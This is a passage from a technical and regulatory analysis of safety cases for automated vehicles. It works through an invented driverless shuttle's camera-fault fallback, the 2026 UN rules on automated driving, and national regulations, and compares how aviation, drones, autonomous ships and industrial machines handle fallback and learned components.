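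Published methods are more sophisticated than this, but Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA found similar problems in them. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2017) examined 12 proposals, most of which used either Bayesian networks or a theory of partial belief. Graydon and Holloway altered the proposals' own examples and showed that every method could produce an implausible result. In some cases, confidence remained high even when important evidence was missing or contradicted the conclusion. They also found little evidence that any of the methods would give trustworthy results in practice.

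This also affects conservative Bayesian inference, because an assessor should not take *θ* from such a calculation. The history of similar systems is a better source, if there is one. If not, the assessor can calculate how many miles the claim would need at 50%, 80% and 90% prior confidence. If the decision to release the vehicle depends on which of these is right, the evidence is too weak to support it.

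### Do safety cases make anything safer?

Hardly anyone has tested whether safety cases work. Leveson noted that most publications about them only explain how to write one or give opinions. A proper test would compare similar companies with and without safety cases, but regulators usually impose the same rules on a whole industry at once. When Britain introduced safety cases for oil platforms, it also transferred platform inspections to a different regulator, so a fall in accidents could be due to either change or to something else.

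The remaining evidence is mostly individual examples. The platform operator Wilkinson described found missing shutdown valves while writing its safety case, which made that platform safer. But he also knew of poor installations with impressive cases, and the Nimrod's safety case reassured people who should have been worried.

Waymo uses its crash figures to check whether its safety case and release process work. A much higher crash rate than the company predicted would count against them. A low rate is weaker evidence in their favor, because a company with good engineers and cautious managers might have done equally well without a safety case. There is therefore much more reason to think that a careful search for hazards prevents accidents than that the safety case document does.

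### An indicator for the shuttle's fallback

A safety case can also become false after release, when the tyres wear, a supplier changes software or the town alters a junction. Safety performance indicators (SPIs) are meant to reveal this. Each SPI is a measurement with a threshold. Schubert and colleagues describe how developers attach SPIs to particular claims in the safety case. When a measurement crosses its threshold, the team knows which part of the argument to re-examine.

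Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as injuries. Leading indicators measure things that tend to come before harm, such as near misses or slow fault detection. TRL's *In use monitoring of AVs Outcome reporting*, a British study for regulators, recommends using both, because a single measure based on traffic accident statistics is not enough.

In this invented example, the team has to support the claim that the shuttle stops safely if its front camera fails. Ten shuttles that each run ten hours a day drive 36,500 hours a year. If a camera fails once every 10,000 hours, the fleet has three or four failures a year, and it would take 82 years to collect 300. The team therefore needs a leading indicator. Every shuttle makes a test stop each night in a closed lane at the depot. Software freezes the camera picture, and the shuttle has to detect this and stop by itself. The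 team records the detection time and the deceleration, and uses them to calculate *D*, the stopping distance from the top speed of 40 km/h.

*D* is about 26 metres with the safety case's values of half a second and 3 metres per second squared. If *D* exceeds 28 metres, the team investigates. If it reaches 30 metres, the limit of the scanner tests, the team stops relying on the claim and lowers the speed limit.

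Suppose an update increases the detection time to 0.7 seconds. *D* rises to 28.4 metres, and the team starts to investigate. Meanwhile, worn tyres reduce the deceleration to 2.8 metres per second squared. On its own, this would raise *D* only to 27.6 metres, but the two changes together bring it to 29.8. Separate limits on detection time and tyre wear might have allowed both changes. If the team lowers the speed limit to 35 km/h, *D* falls to about 24 metres.

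The fleet makes 300 test stops in 30 nights. If none is longer than 28 metres, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that fewer than one stop in 100 would be, at least under depot conditions. After an update that could affect detection or braking, the count has to start again. The test covers only frozen pictures, so blurred ones need a separate test. The team should still review every real camera failure, because three or four a year are too few to show a trend.

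The records also need enough detail. Salako and Muhammad consider a monitor that can fail by braking needlessly or by not braking when it should. They show that if a log counts failures without separating these two kinds, even a cautious assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. Separating them afterwards is hard, because if the shuttle brakes and nobody is hurt, the team still doesn't know whether it had to brake. The team has to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, usually in a simulation, and the answer depends on that simulation.

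### Near-crashes as a warning

Near misses are more common than crashes, so they could provide a warning much earlier. In October 2026, the European Commission presented results on this to the UN group that works on automated driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The researchers tested how well each indicator distinguished crashes from normal driving. They used SHRP2, a large American collection of recordings from ordinary drivers' cars, with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes.

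They expressed the results as an "area under the curve", the chance that the indicator rates a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen piece of normal driving. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect indicator 1. Distance headway, the gap to the vehicle in front, scored 0.883. Time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed, scored 0.832.

Even with scores this good, almost all alarms can be false. An indicator with a score of 0.883 might, at one setting, flag 80% of the stretches of driving that end in a crash and 20% of normal stretches. If one stretch in 100,000 ends in a crash, only about one alarm in 25,000 precedes a crash. Such an indicator is more useful for comparing thousands of hours of driving before and after an update than for judging a single event.

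Each indicator also misses some dangers. If the shuttle and the van ahead are both travelling at 40 km/h, 5 metres apart, the time to collision is infinite because the gap isn't closing, but the shuttle would probably hit the van if the van braked hard. *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (2023) compares 33 safety measures from publications between 1967 and 2022, and warns against accepting one without justifying its assumptions. Assumptions that suit human drivers may not apply to a machine. A short headway often means that a person is impatient or distracted, but an automated vehicle may keep the same headway on purpose because it reacts faster.

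The most serious gap is in detecting mistakes that don't affect how the vehicle moves. If the shuttle's network fails to recognise a woman on the pavement, both of the Commission's indicators show no problem unless she steps into the road. The team therefore also needs an indicator for perception, such as how often the camera software and the laser scanner give conflicting detections of people.

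## What do regulators now require?

On 24 June 2026, WP.29, the United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle rules, adopted the first worldwide regulations for vehicles that drive themselves. The regulations centre on the safety case. A company that wants approval for a vehicle like the town shuttle will have to show an authority its whole argument, including what the vehicle does after a fault, but the company chooses most of the numbers in that argument.

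### One set of requirements, two treaties

WP.29 adopted two texts with largely the same technical content, because countries regulate vehicles under two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement based on type approval. A national authority examines a type of vehicle before anyone may sell it, and other countries recognise the approval. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) belongs to a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Each country has to write GTR 26 into its own law, as AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains.

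Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent it to the member countries on 30 July, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object by 30 January 2027. It will not bind a country that objects or gives notice that it won't apply the regulation from that date. The formal notice allows six months for objections, although UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules were expected to take effect in about a month.

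GTR 26 places a weaker duty on governments. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country should start a process to adopt some or all of the regulation, and must explain in writing if it decides it cannot. Countries may also set stricter rules.

Under the 1958 agreement, if the authority that grants the approval accepts a weak argument about camera failures, the manufacturer can sell the shuttle in other countries too. At a meeting in January 2026, Switzerland asked whether a paragraph on the competencies of approval authorities also applied to those that receive an approval from abroad. The UK replied that it applied only to those that grant one, according to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that indexes the UN documents.

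### What the manufacturer has to supply

The manufacturer first needs a company-level safety management system, the processes by which it controls safety from development until the vehicles leave service. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, notes that this includes regular internal and external audits. The manufacturer also needs a safety case, which must use claims, arguments and evidence to show that a particular driving feature is free from unreasonable risk.

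The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and real roads. For the shuttle's frozen camera, a simulator could freeze the picture at thousands of different moments. A track test could show whether the real camera and brakes respond as the simulator predicts. Driving on public roads would show how often the shuttle stops for a fault that isn't there. The authority judges whether the three kinds of evidence together cover enough.

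A late amendment, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, requires the manufacturer to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. For instance, simulated trips cannot support a claim about driving in low sun if the simulator cannot reproduce glare.

Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes several testing clauses, including one that requires the manufacturer to explain the "methodology, metrics, and targets" it uses to decide that its tests cover the operational design domain (ODD) and its edges. Foretellix, which sells software for measuring such coverage, concludes that miles driven are not evidence. That seems too strong, because real-world testing is one of the three required kinds of testing, but a mileage total without a description of the conditions would not be enough.

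After release, the manufacturer has to monitor its vehicles, notify the authority promptly of critical occurrences and report regularly on wider trends. Every vehicle also needs a data recorder. The June amendments made it mandatory to keep images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. In Tempe, the radar first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, so such a recording would have covered everything from detection to impact.

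The authority then audits the management system, assesses the test environments and the safety case, and may run its own tests. The draft also required an independent review of the safety case but did not specify whether the reviewer had to come from outside the company.

### Nominal, critical and failure situations

The rules divide driving into three kinds of situation. In Foretellix's explanation, a nominal situation is ordinary driving, and a critical situation calls for prompt action to avoid a crash or make it less severe. In a failure situation, a fault such as a broken sensor or computer compromises the system's ability to drive. The manufacturer must describe how it found scenarios of all three kinds, and the scenarios must include some in which the vehicle has to start a fallback.

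For the shuttle, a quiet street would be a nominal situation, a child running out between parked cars would be a critical one, and a frozen camera would be a failure. Low sun is harder to classify because glare is a functional insufficiency, which this definition does not count as a failure situation, so a team that tested its fallback only against broken parts would miss it. A fault can also occur during a critical situation, such as when the camera freezes just as the child runs out, and a team that works through the three types of situation separately may never test the two together.

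The June amendments require the manufacturer to describe how the feature responds to failures, including by fallback, redundancy, diversity or the removal of driving functions. For the shuttle, the description might cover driving slowly to a stopping place after a camera fault (fallback), the second steering motor (redundancy), the laser scanner alongside the camera (diversity) and the ban on crossing junctions with traffic lights when the camera is unavailable (removal of functions).

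The clause requires a description but sets no minimum. A manufacturer could truthfully report that its shuttle has a single brake circuit. It would then have to argue that losing the brakes in a driverless vehicle is not an unreasonable risk, and would probably fail. The rule therefore works in extreme cases without specifying any parts, but it is less help to an inspector deciding whether a detection time of one second is short enough.

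The draft was more specific about collisions, requiring the vehicle to remain stationary afterwards unless a "road safety agent" directed it to move. Cruise's robotaxi, which dragged a pedestrian while pulling over, would have broken this rule. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers in the US, objects that in many places no such agent will arrive quickly. A car stopped on a fast road for half an hour is also dangerous. Koopman's advice after the Cruise crash, to move only once it is clear where everyone is, would partly address both concerns.

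### With and without a fallback user

The rules distinguish between ADSF-1 features, which rely on a fallback user (a person in the vehicle who takes over on request), and ADSF-2 features, which do not. The shuttle has no staff on board, so its feature is ADSF-2.

An ADSF-1 feature must check that the user is ready before handing over control. If the user doesn't respond, the feature must bring the vehicle to a mitigated risk condition, the UN's name for a minimal risk condition. The draft required the system to monitor whether the user was "awake" and "correctly seated", but a user can be both while absorbed in a film.

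In October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed stricter rules for this handover, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs. The vehicle would switch off any film it was showing when the handover began. The user would have to be in a position to operate the controls and to have responded appropriately. The system would give up control gradually and could take it back if the user was not driving safely. If there was too little time for these steps, the system would skip the handover and go straight to a mitigated risk condition.

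The rules are less settled on how the two types should differ when they stop by themselves. In April 2026, SAE International proposed guidance that would require both to aim for a safe place and obey traffic rules after leaving the ODD, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). Another proposal that month was to delete an explanation of the differences from the draft guidance, because the working group had not fully explored them.

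### When a bad stop goes unreported

Manufacturers must report when a vehicle needs to reach a mitigated risk condition and fails to. But SAE International pointed out in another proposal, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, that the text does not require a report if the vehicle reaches that condition in an unsafe place (a term the regulation does not define) or gets into a conflict with other traffic on the way there.

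Suppose a fleet of shuttles attempts 100 fallback stops in a year. In two, the shuttle never reaches a stable stop. In another 15, it stops just behind a blind bend or across the exit of a fire station. On SAE International's reading, the authority would hear about only the first two under this heading, and the other 15 would count as successes. Many of the Waymo cars that stood at San Francisco's junctions during the power cut could also count as successes. The authority would learn of some bad stops in other ways, for example because somebody was hurt, but it might not learn of a blocked ambulance.

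A company can close much of this gap for itself by recording where each fallback stop ended, how long it lasted and whether anyone had to brake or swerve. It could add these figures to the safety case as safety performance indicators, but the regulator would still depend on the company to share them.

The UK listed further open questions in a September 2026 paper. A vehicle may stop because of a collision, a fault, a remote shutdown, an exit from its ODD or a user who doesn't take over. The UK asked how to define the resulting condition and assess its risk, whether the feature should then deactivate, and what duties continue. For features without a fallback user, the paper also sets out three options for handling data recording after the vehicle leaves its ODD.

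If the shuttle's driving system deactivates permanently after a stop, the shuttle cannot move aside for a fire engine. If the system stays active, the shuttle may drive off again because a loose connector happens to be making contact. The regulation could let the shuttle move a short distance at walking pace after a check by a remote assistant, but keep it out of service until somebody has found the fault.

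Another British paper, from October, sorts remote support into four categories: shutting a feature down, monitoring the fleet, giving the vehicle information, and driving it. It suggests that new requirements may be needed for what a vehicle does when expected support doesn't arrive. The San Francisco power cut is a good argument for such requirements.

### The November guidance and end-to-end systems

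A guidance document went to WP.29 for its session of 16 to 20 November 2026. It is meant to help manufacturers and authorities apply the rules to particular vehicles, decide what evidence they need and reach similar judgements in different countries. It covers failure situations, the structure of the safety case and monitoring after release. The May draft included templates for in-service reports and defined the thresholds for a critical occurrence, but it introduced no new obligations. The thresholds help manufacturers decide when an event is serious enough to report, not how safe the vehicle has to be.

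The agenda for the next phase of the work includes end-to-end systems, in which one learned model does all the driving. In October, Japan proposed first identifying the problems these systems raise, then discussing whether they need their own requirements, and only then amending the text. Japan sees advantages in them, including flexible driving and less need for detailed maps. It is concerned that nobody can see how the model reaches a decision, that the model's behaviour is hard to reproduce, and that investigators may be unable to find the cause of an accident.

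The requirement to describe redundancy and diversity is also hard to apply to these systems. A manufacturer can describe the second computer and the separate emergency brake, but the network may have no separate part that detects pedestrians, and so nothing to duplicate. Until the rules change, approval will probably depend heavily on tests of the whole vehicle and on the safeguards around the network.

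*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, calls the rules the start of an evolving framework. The working group has planned its next phase until at least 2028.

### The European Union, Britain and China

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), last consolidated in March 2026, sets the EU's own rules for fully automated vehicles. Its clauses on faults are more concrete than the UN text. Under the 2022 version, the system must diagnose its own faults and carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre if a failure is serious enough. The vehicle should then aim to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared, though it may brake harder after a severe failure, and stop in the safest possible place. It may leave that place only after its own checks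 or an operator have confirmed that the cause is gone. This would deal with the shuttle's loose connector if the checks were good enough to find it.

The 2022 text also gives an indicative figure for the overall risk, about one death in 10 million hours of operation, but a manufacturer may use another measure if it can justify it. To show with 95% confidence that a vehicle meets the figure, a company would need about 30 million hours without a death. The town's ten shuttles, which together run 36,500 hours a year, would take more than 800 years to reach that total.

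The EU also limits how many people are exposed if a safety case is wrong. A manufacturer may sell at most 1,500 cars of a type per year, with an exception for automated valet parking, in which an empty car parks itself. If 1,500 cars each ran ten hours a day, they would drive about 5.5 million hours a year. At the indicative rate, this would mean roughly one death every two years. If the safety case understated the risk by a factor of ten, there would be about five deaths a year, far fewer than in an unlimited fleet. The cap limits deaths even if nobody has spotted the mistake, but a small fleet also takes longer to produce evidence.

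Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 requires safety principles under which self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, a standard close to one of the options in the Law Commission's consultation. Each vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or developer, that is responsible for how the vehicle drives. If no one on board is responsible for the vehicle, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. The Act makes it a crime to give the authorities false safety information or to withhold it, with heavier penalties if somebody dies or is seriously injured. Such an offence could cover conduct like Cruise's silence about the dragging, although a prosecutor would still have to prove it. The Act leaves much of the technical detail to secondary legislation.

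China voted for the UN rules and is writing a national regulation based on the draft of GTR 26. Its representative told the UN working party in January that the Chinese version would contain additional and more detailed provisions. A manufacturer could therefore use much of the same safety case in China, but would probably need more evidence.

### The United States

The US voted in favour too, but has no federal rule that requires a safety case. Federal vehicle safety standards must be objective and practicable, with tests that let manufacturers determine for themselves whether their vehicles comply. Sidley thinks the US will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations. MEMA (2026), which represents parts suppliers, supports a new federal standard based on the UN text.

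NHTSA began work in March on performance requirements for automated driving systems, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). The government's regulatory agenda for July lists an advance notice (a request for views before there is a draft rule) on performance assessments, according to Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026). NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, with possible chapters on safety cases, remote assistance and behaviour after a crash. The public can comment until 31 July 2027.

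For now, federal oversight mostly begins after something has gone wrong. Companies must report certain crashes, and NHTSA can open defect investigations that may lead to recalls. Between mid-June and the end of 2025, NHTSA received reports of 517 crashes involving automated driving systems. By July 2026, its follow-up on crash reports, including those on driver assistance, had contributed to seven investigations and seven recalls.

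NHTSA has more control over vehicles that need an exemption from the standards, for example because they have no steering wheel. It can now attach operating conditions to the exemption and change them as the system develops, much as a safety case ties its claims to an ODD. A robotaxi built from an ordinary car that meets all the standards needs no exemption, so these conditions don't apply to it.

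The states regulate much of the rest, as California did when it barred Waymo from its freeways in November. The US transport secretary wants mandatory safety management systems, fewer caps on deployment and a voluntary federal pilot programme that would override state laws, according to a letter quoted by Holland & Knight (2026). If Congress overrode the states before NHTSA had finished its standard, perhaps nobody could order a restriction like California's until the agency had established a defect.

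### Can a rule work without numbers?

The American consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) and the Alliance both objected, in their February comments, to the draft's requirement that the system drive at least as safely as a "competent and careful human driver". Neither organisation can see how anyone would measure this.

They disagree about what to do instead. The Alliance wants regulators to rely on "absence of unreasonable risk" until researchers have developed measurable criteria for specific scenarios. It supports safety cases in principle, but opposes having an authority review them before deployment. In its view, NHTSA has no legal power to conduct such reviews, no country has the expertise to conduct them at the depth the draft proposes, and the draft sets no deadline for a decision. It prefers audits and document reviews like those US regulators already carry out. It also complains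 that a manufacturer must cover "reasonably foreseeable" situations without being told how many scenarios are enough.

Consumer Reports wants objective criteria and an independent assessment of each safety case. It warns that safety cases could otherwise become "unreviewed self-attestations". It also wants crash reports to state the miles driven, whether a system failed, whether the vehicle had left its ODD, whether it tried to reach a minimal risk condition and whether a remote assistant was involved. The statistics would then cover the fallback for the first time.

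"Absence of unreasonable risk" is no easier to measure than the human benchmark, which the Alliance rightly calls vague. If manufacturers cannot certify a vehicle against the human benchmark, they probably could not certify it against "absence of unreasonable risk" either. The Alliance's point about expertise is stronger. An authority without the people to judge a safety case will either delay a good vehicle or approve a bad one, and a fixed threshold would at least give its inspectors something to check.

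Fixed thresholds have a problem of their own, because the right figure depends on the vehicle. Half a second to detect a frozen camera may be enough for a shuttle at 40 km/h. A truck at 100 km/h with the same detection time, braking at 3 metres per second squared, needs about 143 metres to stop, so the same half-second is safe only if its remaining sensors can see that far. A rule could instead compare two measurements:

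*stopping distance after the fault* ≤ *proven range of the sensors that still work*

An inspector freezes the camera while the vehicle is at top speed and measures how far it travels before stopping. The shuttle passes because it stops in 26 metres and the team has tested the scanner at 30 metres. It would fail if an update raised the detection time to 1.5 seconds. The rule doesn't prescribe a detection time or sensor, but the test gives the clear pass or fail that American law requires. Manufacturers might design for the faults on the official list and neglect others, so the safety case would still have to cover unlisted faults.

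No pass/fail test exists for whether the shuttle's network recognises people in unusual coats or whether its remote assistants can cope with a citywide blackout. An authority has to judge an argument on these questions, so the Consumer Reports demand for an independent assessor is stronger here. A sensible rule would therefore set pass/fail tests for the response to known faults and leave the open-ended questions to the safety case.

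The Alliance also worries about lawsuits. American courts can order a company to hand over internal documents, and the draft states that the system's driving behaviour "shall not cause" a collision. The Alliance wants protection against the use of internal safety analyses as admissions. This concern is reasonable because defeaters help only if engineers write down their doubts. If a note about scratched scanners could cause the company to lose a lawsuit, its lawyers may prefer that nobody writes it. But complete protection would also shield a company that knew about the scratches and did nothing, so it might be better to protect only the doubts that a company recorded and then dealt with.

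## How do aircraft, ships and industrial machines handle the same problem?

Measuring how far the shuttle travels after a camera fault is a useful test because a stationary shuttle is usually safe. An aeroplane can't stop in the air, and a ship drifts when its engines stop. A factory robot can often stop within half a second. These differences affect what engineers in each field have to prove and how much they leave to learned components.

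### Airliners: keep flying to an airport

The safety argument for an airliner starts from "failure conditions", the effects that failures could have on the aircraft and the people in it. European and American guidance for large aeroplanes sets a limit for each severity:

| Severity | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D |
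| Major | Much more work for the crew, perhaps injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A |

Aircraft must be designed so that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. As Pai explains, the numerical limits apply to hardware, and software guidance deliberately avoids failure probabilities. Instead, the assurance level sets how rigorously software must be developed, much as the ASIL does in cars. Confirming the strictest limit by flying would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, so the argument relies mostly on analysis of the design.

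An airliner's counterpart to the roadside is a diversion airport, which may be hours away. Authorities limit how far twin-engine airliners may fly from one, for many aircraft to 180 minutes with one engine stopped. Suppose each engine fails once in 100,000 hours. The chance of losing one engine in a given hour and the other during a three-hour diversion is

(2 × 10⁻⁵) × (3 × 10⁻⁵) = 6 × 10⁻¹⁰,

which is within the limit of one in a billion. With a six-hour diversion, it would be over the limit. If one engine failure in 1,000 had a cause that also stopped the other engine, such as contaminated fuel, the result would be about 20 times the limit. A driverless car may need its backup for only ten seconds, so it can tolerate a much less reliable one.

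The safety argument for an aircraft on the ground can take the same form as the shuttle's. Pai's warning system for "no entry" signs assumes that the aircraft taxis at 15.4 metres a second, the pilot takes three seconds to react and the brakes slow it at 6 metres per second squared. At those values, the aircraft needs about 66 metres to stop. The system has to detect the sign from 85 metres, which leaves 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, to examine the 12 images.

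### Drones: choose where to come down

A company that inspects roofs with a small drone could hardly produce the evidence required for an airliner. Many authorities instead accept the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method from JARUS, a group of national aviation authorities. The operator describes the flight and rates its ground risk and air risk. Ground risk depends on the drone's size and speed and the number of people below, while air risk depends on how likely the drone is to meet other aircraft. Together, the two ratings give one of six assurance levels, which determines how strong the evidence must be for a list of safety objectives, such as crew training and maintenance. The operator collects this evidence in a safety portfolio, which serves much the same purpose as a safety case.

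SORA also divides the space around the flight. The drone normally stays inside its planned area. If it strays into the contingency volume around that area, it follows a contingency procedure, such as returning home or landing at a prepared spot. If it leaves the contingency volume, the operator treats it as out of control. An emergency procedure, perhaps cutting the motors, should then bring it down within a buffer zone on the ground. Keeping the drone out of the areas beyond the buffer zone is called containment.

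Under a simple rule, the buffer must be at least as wide as the drone's height above the ground. Without wind or air resistance, a drone whose motors fail at a height of 100 metres while it is flying at 20 metres a second would land about 90 metres further on, inside a 100-metre buffer. At 25 metres a second, it would land about 113 metres away, outside the buffer, so a faster drone needs a better calculation than this rule.

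Crashing a drone deliberately can be the safe outcome if the ground below is empty. The operator has to show that the device that ends the flight still works when the autopilot has failed. If both run on the same computer, one fault could send the drone over a crowd and leave no way to bring it down.

### Learned components in the air

Aviation software standards require engineers to trace code back to requirements and check that their tests have exercised the code. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that checking test coverage reveals almost nothing about a neural network. Every input exercises all of its neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage.

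EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has responded with "learning assurance". The developer has to show that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the network performs well enough on data it has not seen. EASA does not relax its requirements just because a network is a small part of a larger system. Initially, it accepts only networks trained before use on labelled examples, and none at assurance levels A or B, which cover failures that could kill people. Robotaxis, by contrast, already use learned components to detect pedestrians with nobody at the wheel.

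The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) works case by case. Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, and the FAA agreed on how to show compliance for a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude. They chose this function because it is only level D and the pilot makes the decision.

A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, a European standards body, is writing a standard called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. It covers two linked development processes, one for the data and the trained model and one for installing the model on the aircraft. Between the two processes, engineers have to check that the model still performs as it did in training, because the aircraft's computer may run it differently.

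According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the first release covers only levels C and D, because the committee has not agreed on guidance for A and B. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on the draft until mid-September 2025. The committee's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), gave a publication target of June 2026, but it is unclear whether the committee met it. EUROCAE's *WG-114* gives a target of June 2027 for a separate report on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

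The FAA is concerned that the standard emphasises the development process over the finished model. It wants applicants to state and demonstrate properties such as the model's expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in the input. This concern seems justified, because a careful process does not guarantee a good network. Pai expects that learned components will need numerical failure limits as well as assurance levels, which would be new for software. But measurements alone won't be enough for level A. Pai's requirement was based on the mildest of the four limits and still called for more than 26,000 independent test images, and the strictest limit is a million times lower.

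EASA's rules are also unfinished. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that the agency's first proposal, from November 2025, covers AI that assists people or works with them. Comments closed in March, and as of September the agency had not responded to them. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular fields of aviation. In June, EASA also released draft guidance on "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. An aircraft that flies itself with a learned component in a critical role would therefore need an approval that neither the first proposal nor the joint standard covers.

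### Ships: stopping the engines does not stop the ship

IMO (2026), the United Nations agency for shipping, announced the first global safety code for autonomous ships on 21 May 2026. The voluntary code took effect on 1 July and applies to cargo ships. IMO plans to adopt a mandatory version in 2030 and bring it into force in 2032, although several delegations called these dates unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. In December 2026, the committee responsible was due to start designing a trial period to gather experience with the voluntary code.

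The full text of the code is in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026). The applicant describes the ship and how it will operate, assesses the risks and tests the design, and the ship's flag state approves the work in stages. The benchmark is the level of safety expected of a conventional ship. Together, these documents cover much of what a safety case would, but the code does not require a single structured argument to connect them.

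Two parts of the code address problems that the robotaxi companies had. The risk assessment must cover both single failures and foreseeable events that affect several systems at once. The applicant must also repeat the affected part of the assessment when the operation changes. The code's example is a remote control centre approved for one ship that takes on a second. Waymo's remote assistants had a similar problem on a larger scale during the San Francisco power cut.

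The code uses "operational design domain" for the limits of an individual system and "operational envelope" for those of the whole ship. Suppose a coastal cargo ship's cameras stop working at night. The camera system is outside its domain, but the ship may still be within its envelope if its radar is good enough. The code calls this a degraded state, and the voyage can continue. If the radar fails too and the ship can no longer stay within its envelope, it must enter a predefined "fallback state". If it cannot maintain that state, a contingency plan takes over. But another chapter of the code describes continued operation at reduced performance as a fallback state, so an applicant needs to define "degraded state" and "fallback state" carefully.

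A fallback state must prevent harm until the ship returns to its envelope, and the applicant must be able to test it. If the risk assessment calls for it, the ship needs several independent fallback states that are available at any time. The code does not specify what the ship should do in them.

Stopping the engines may be reasonable on the open sea, but near a coast it can put the ship aground. The ship also loses most of its steering, because a rudder needs water flowing past it. In March 2024, the crewed container ship *Dali* lost electrical power near Baltimore and hit a bridge, which collapsed, killing six road workers.

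For drifting to be safe, the ship must satisfy

*drift speed* × *time until help arrives* < *distance to the nearest danger*

If wind and current push the ship towards the shore at 3.7 km/h (2 knots) and a tug needs three hours to arrive, the ship drifts about 11 km. It could stop its engines 20 km from the shore, but if it stopped them 5 km away, it would run aground after about 80 minutes. In a channel with the bank 200 metres away, it would do so in just over three minutes. Close to land, the ship therefore has to hold its position under power, anchor if the water is shallow enough, or keep going to a safer place.

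The code supports these options by requiring that the ship can drop its anchor automatically or by remote control in a fallback state, and that its machinery keeps working well enough to support the fallback even if the data link fails. Like the shuttle's team, the applicant could work out in advance which response suits each part of the route, but the choice would also depend on the wind and tide.

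A human master, on board or ashore, remains responsible for the ship at all times, and the crew or remote operators must always be ready to take over. Relying on them to do so is more realistic at sea than on a road because they often have minutes to understand the situation, though not in a 200-metre channel.

The code has no chapter on learned components. Its software principles require all decision-making to be transparent and explainable. A large neural network can hardly meet that requirement in full, so each flag state will have to decide what explanation is enough. Farrell and colleagues describe a more specific approach for an underwater vehicle that inspects pipes and cables. Its engineers used Goal Structuring Notation for the safety argument and separately verified both the neural networks that interpret the sonar images and parts of the complete control system. That is closer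 to what a flag state would need, but an unmanned inspection vehicle is far less dangerous than a cargo ship.

### Factories and mines: control the site

Makers of industrial machines usually base their safety argument on a risk assessment and compliance with machinery standards, many of which build on IEC 61508. They can also control who comes near the machine. A fence, a locked gate or a laser scanner can support the claim that nobody is within reach of a robot arm while it is moving.

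The emergency stop covers cases in which somebody gets in. If a scanner needs 0.1 seconds to detect a person and the arm needs 0.4 seconds to stop, a person walking at 1.6 metres a second, the usual assumption in machinery standards, covers 0.8 metres in that time. The scanner must therefore detect the person at least 0.8 metres from the arm, plus an allowance for an outstretched hand. This is the same as the shuttle's stopping-distance check, except that the person is moving instead of the vehicle.

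Even for industrial machines, "stop" needs a definition. IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes cutting the power immediately from braking under power before cutting it. A robot arm may drop what it is holding if its power is cut immediately.

A learned component can often choose how the robot picks up a part without proof that it always chooses well, because a fence and a conventional stop can support the safety claim. Farrell and colleagues describe a simulated warehouse test in which a runtime monitor checked the distance between an overhead robot and a human worker. The safety case is harder to make when the learned component itself has to detect people. The EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation requires an independent body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning.

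Mines have fewer people than towns, and their operators have more control over who enters. Operators of driverless haul trucks can tag every worker and vehicle and stop the trucks when a tag enters their zone. Fratrik and Nneji (2020) presented UL 4600 to an American partnership on mine automation as a way to organise safety arguments. The talk was a general introduction to the standard and included no worked safety case for a mine.

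In a hypothetical example, the mine claims that the trucks stop whenever someone enters the truck zone. A possible defeater is a visitor without a tag who follows a supervisor's car through the gate. The mine could compare the number of people on the gate camera with the number of tags and track mismatches as an indicator. A rise in mismatches would show that the claim was becoming weaker, even if nobody had been near a truck.

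The trucks' stopping distance still has to be checked. A truck that brakes at 2 metres per second squared on level ground needs about 31 metres to stop from 40 km/h. On a 10% downhill slope, gravity cancels about half the braking, so it needs about 60 metres. The brakes then have to hold the truck's full weight on the slope, perhaps for hours.

An emergency stop could be the wrong response for a drone in the same mine. Farrell and colleagues describe inspection drones that work underground without satellite positioning. A drone that loses its signal should retrace its path and land. The hazards the engineers list include collisions with mine equipment and, at worst, a fire or explosion, so cutting the motors could create the danger the stop was meant to prevent.

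### What depends on being able to stop

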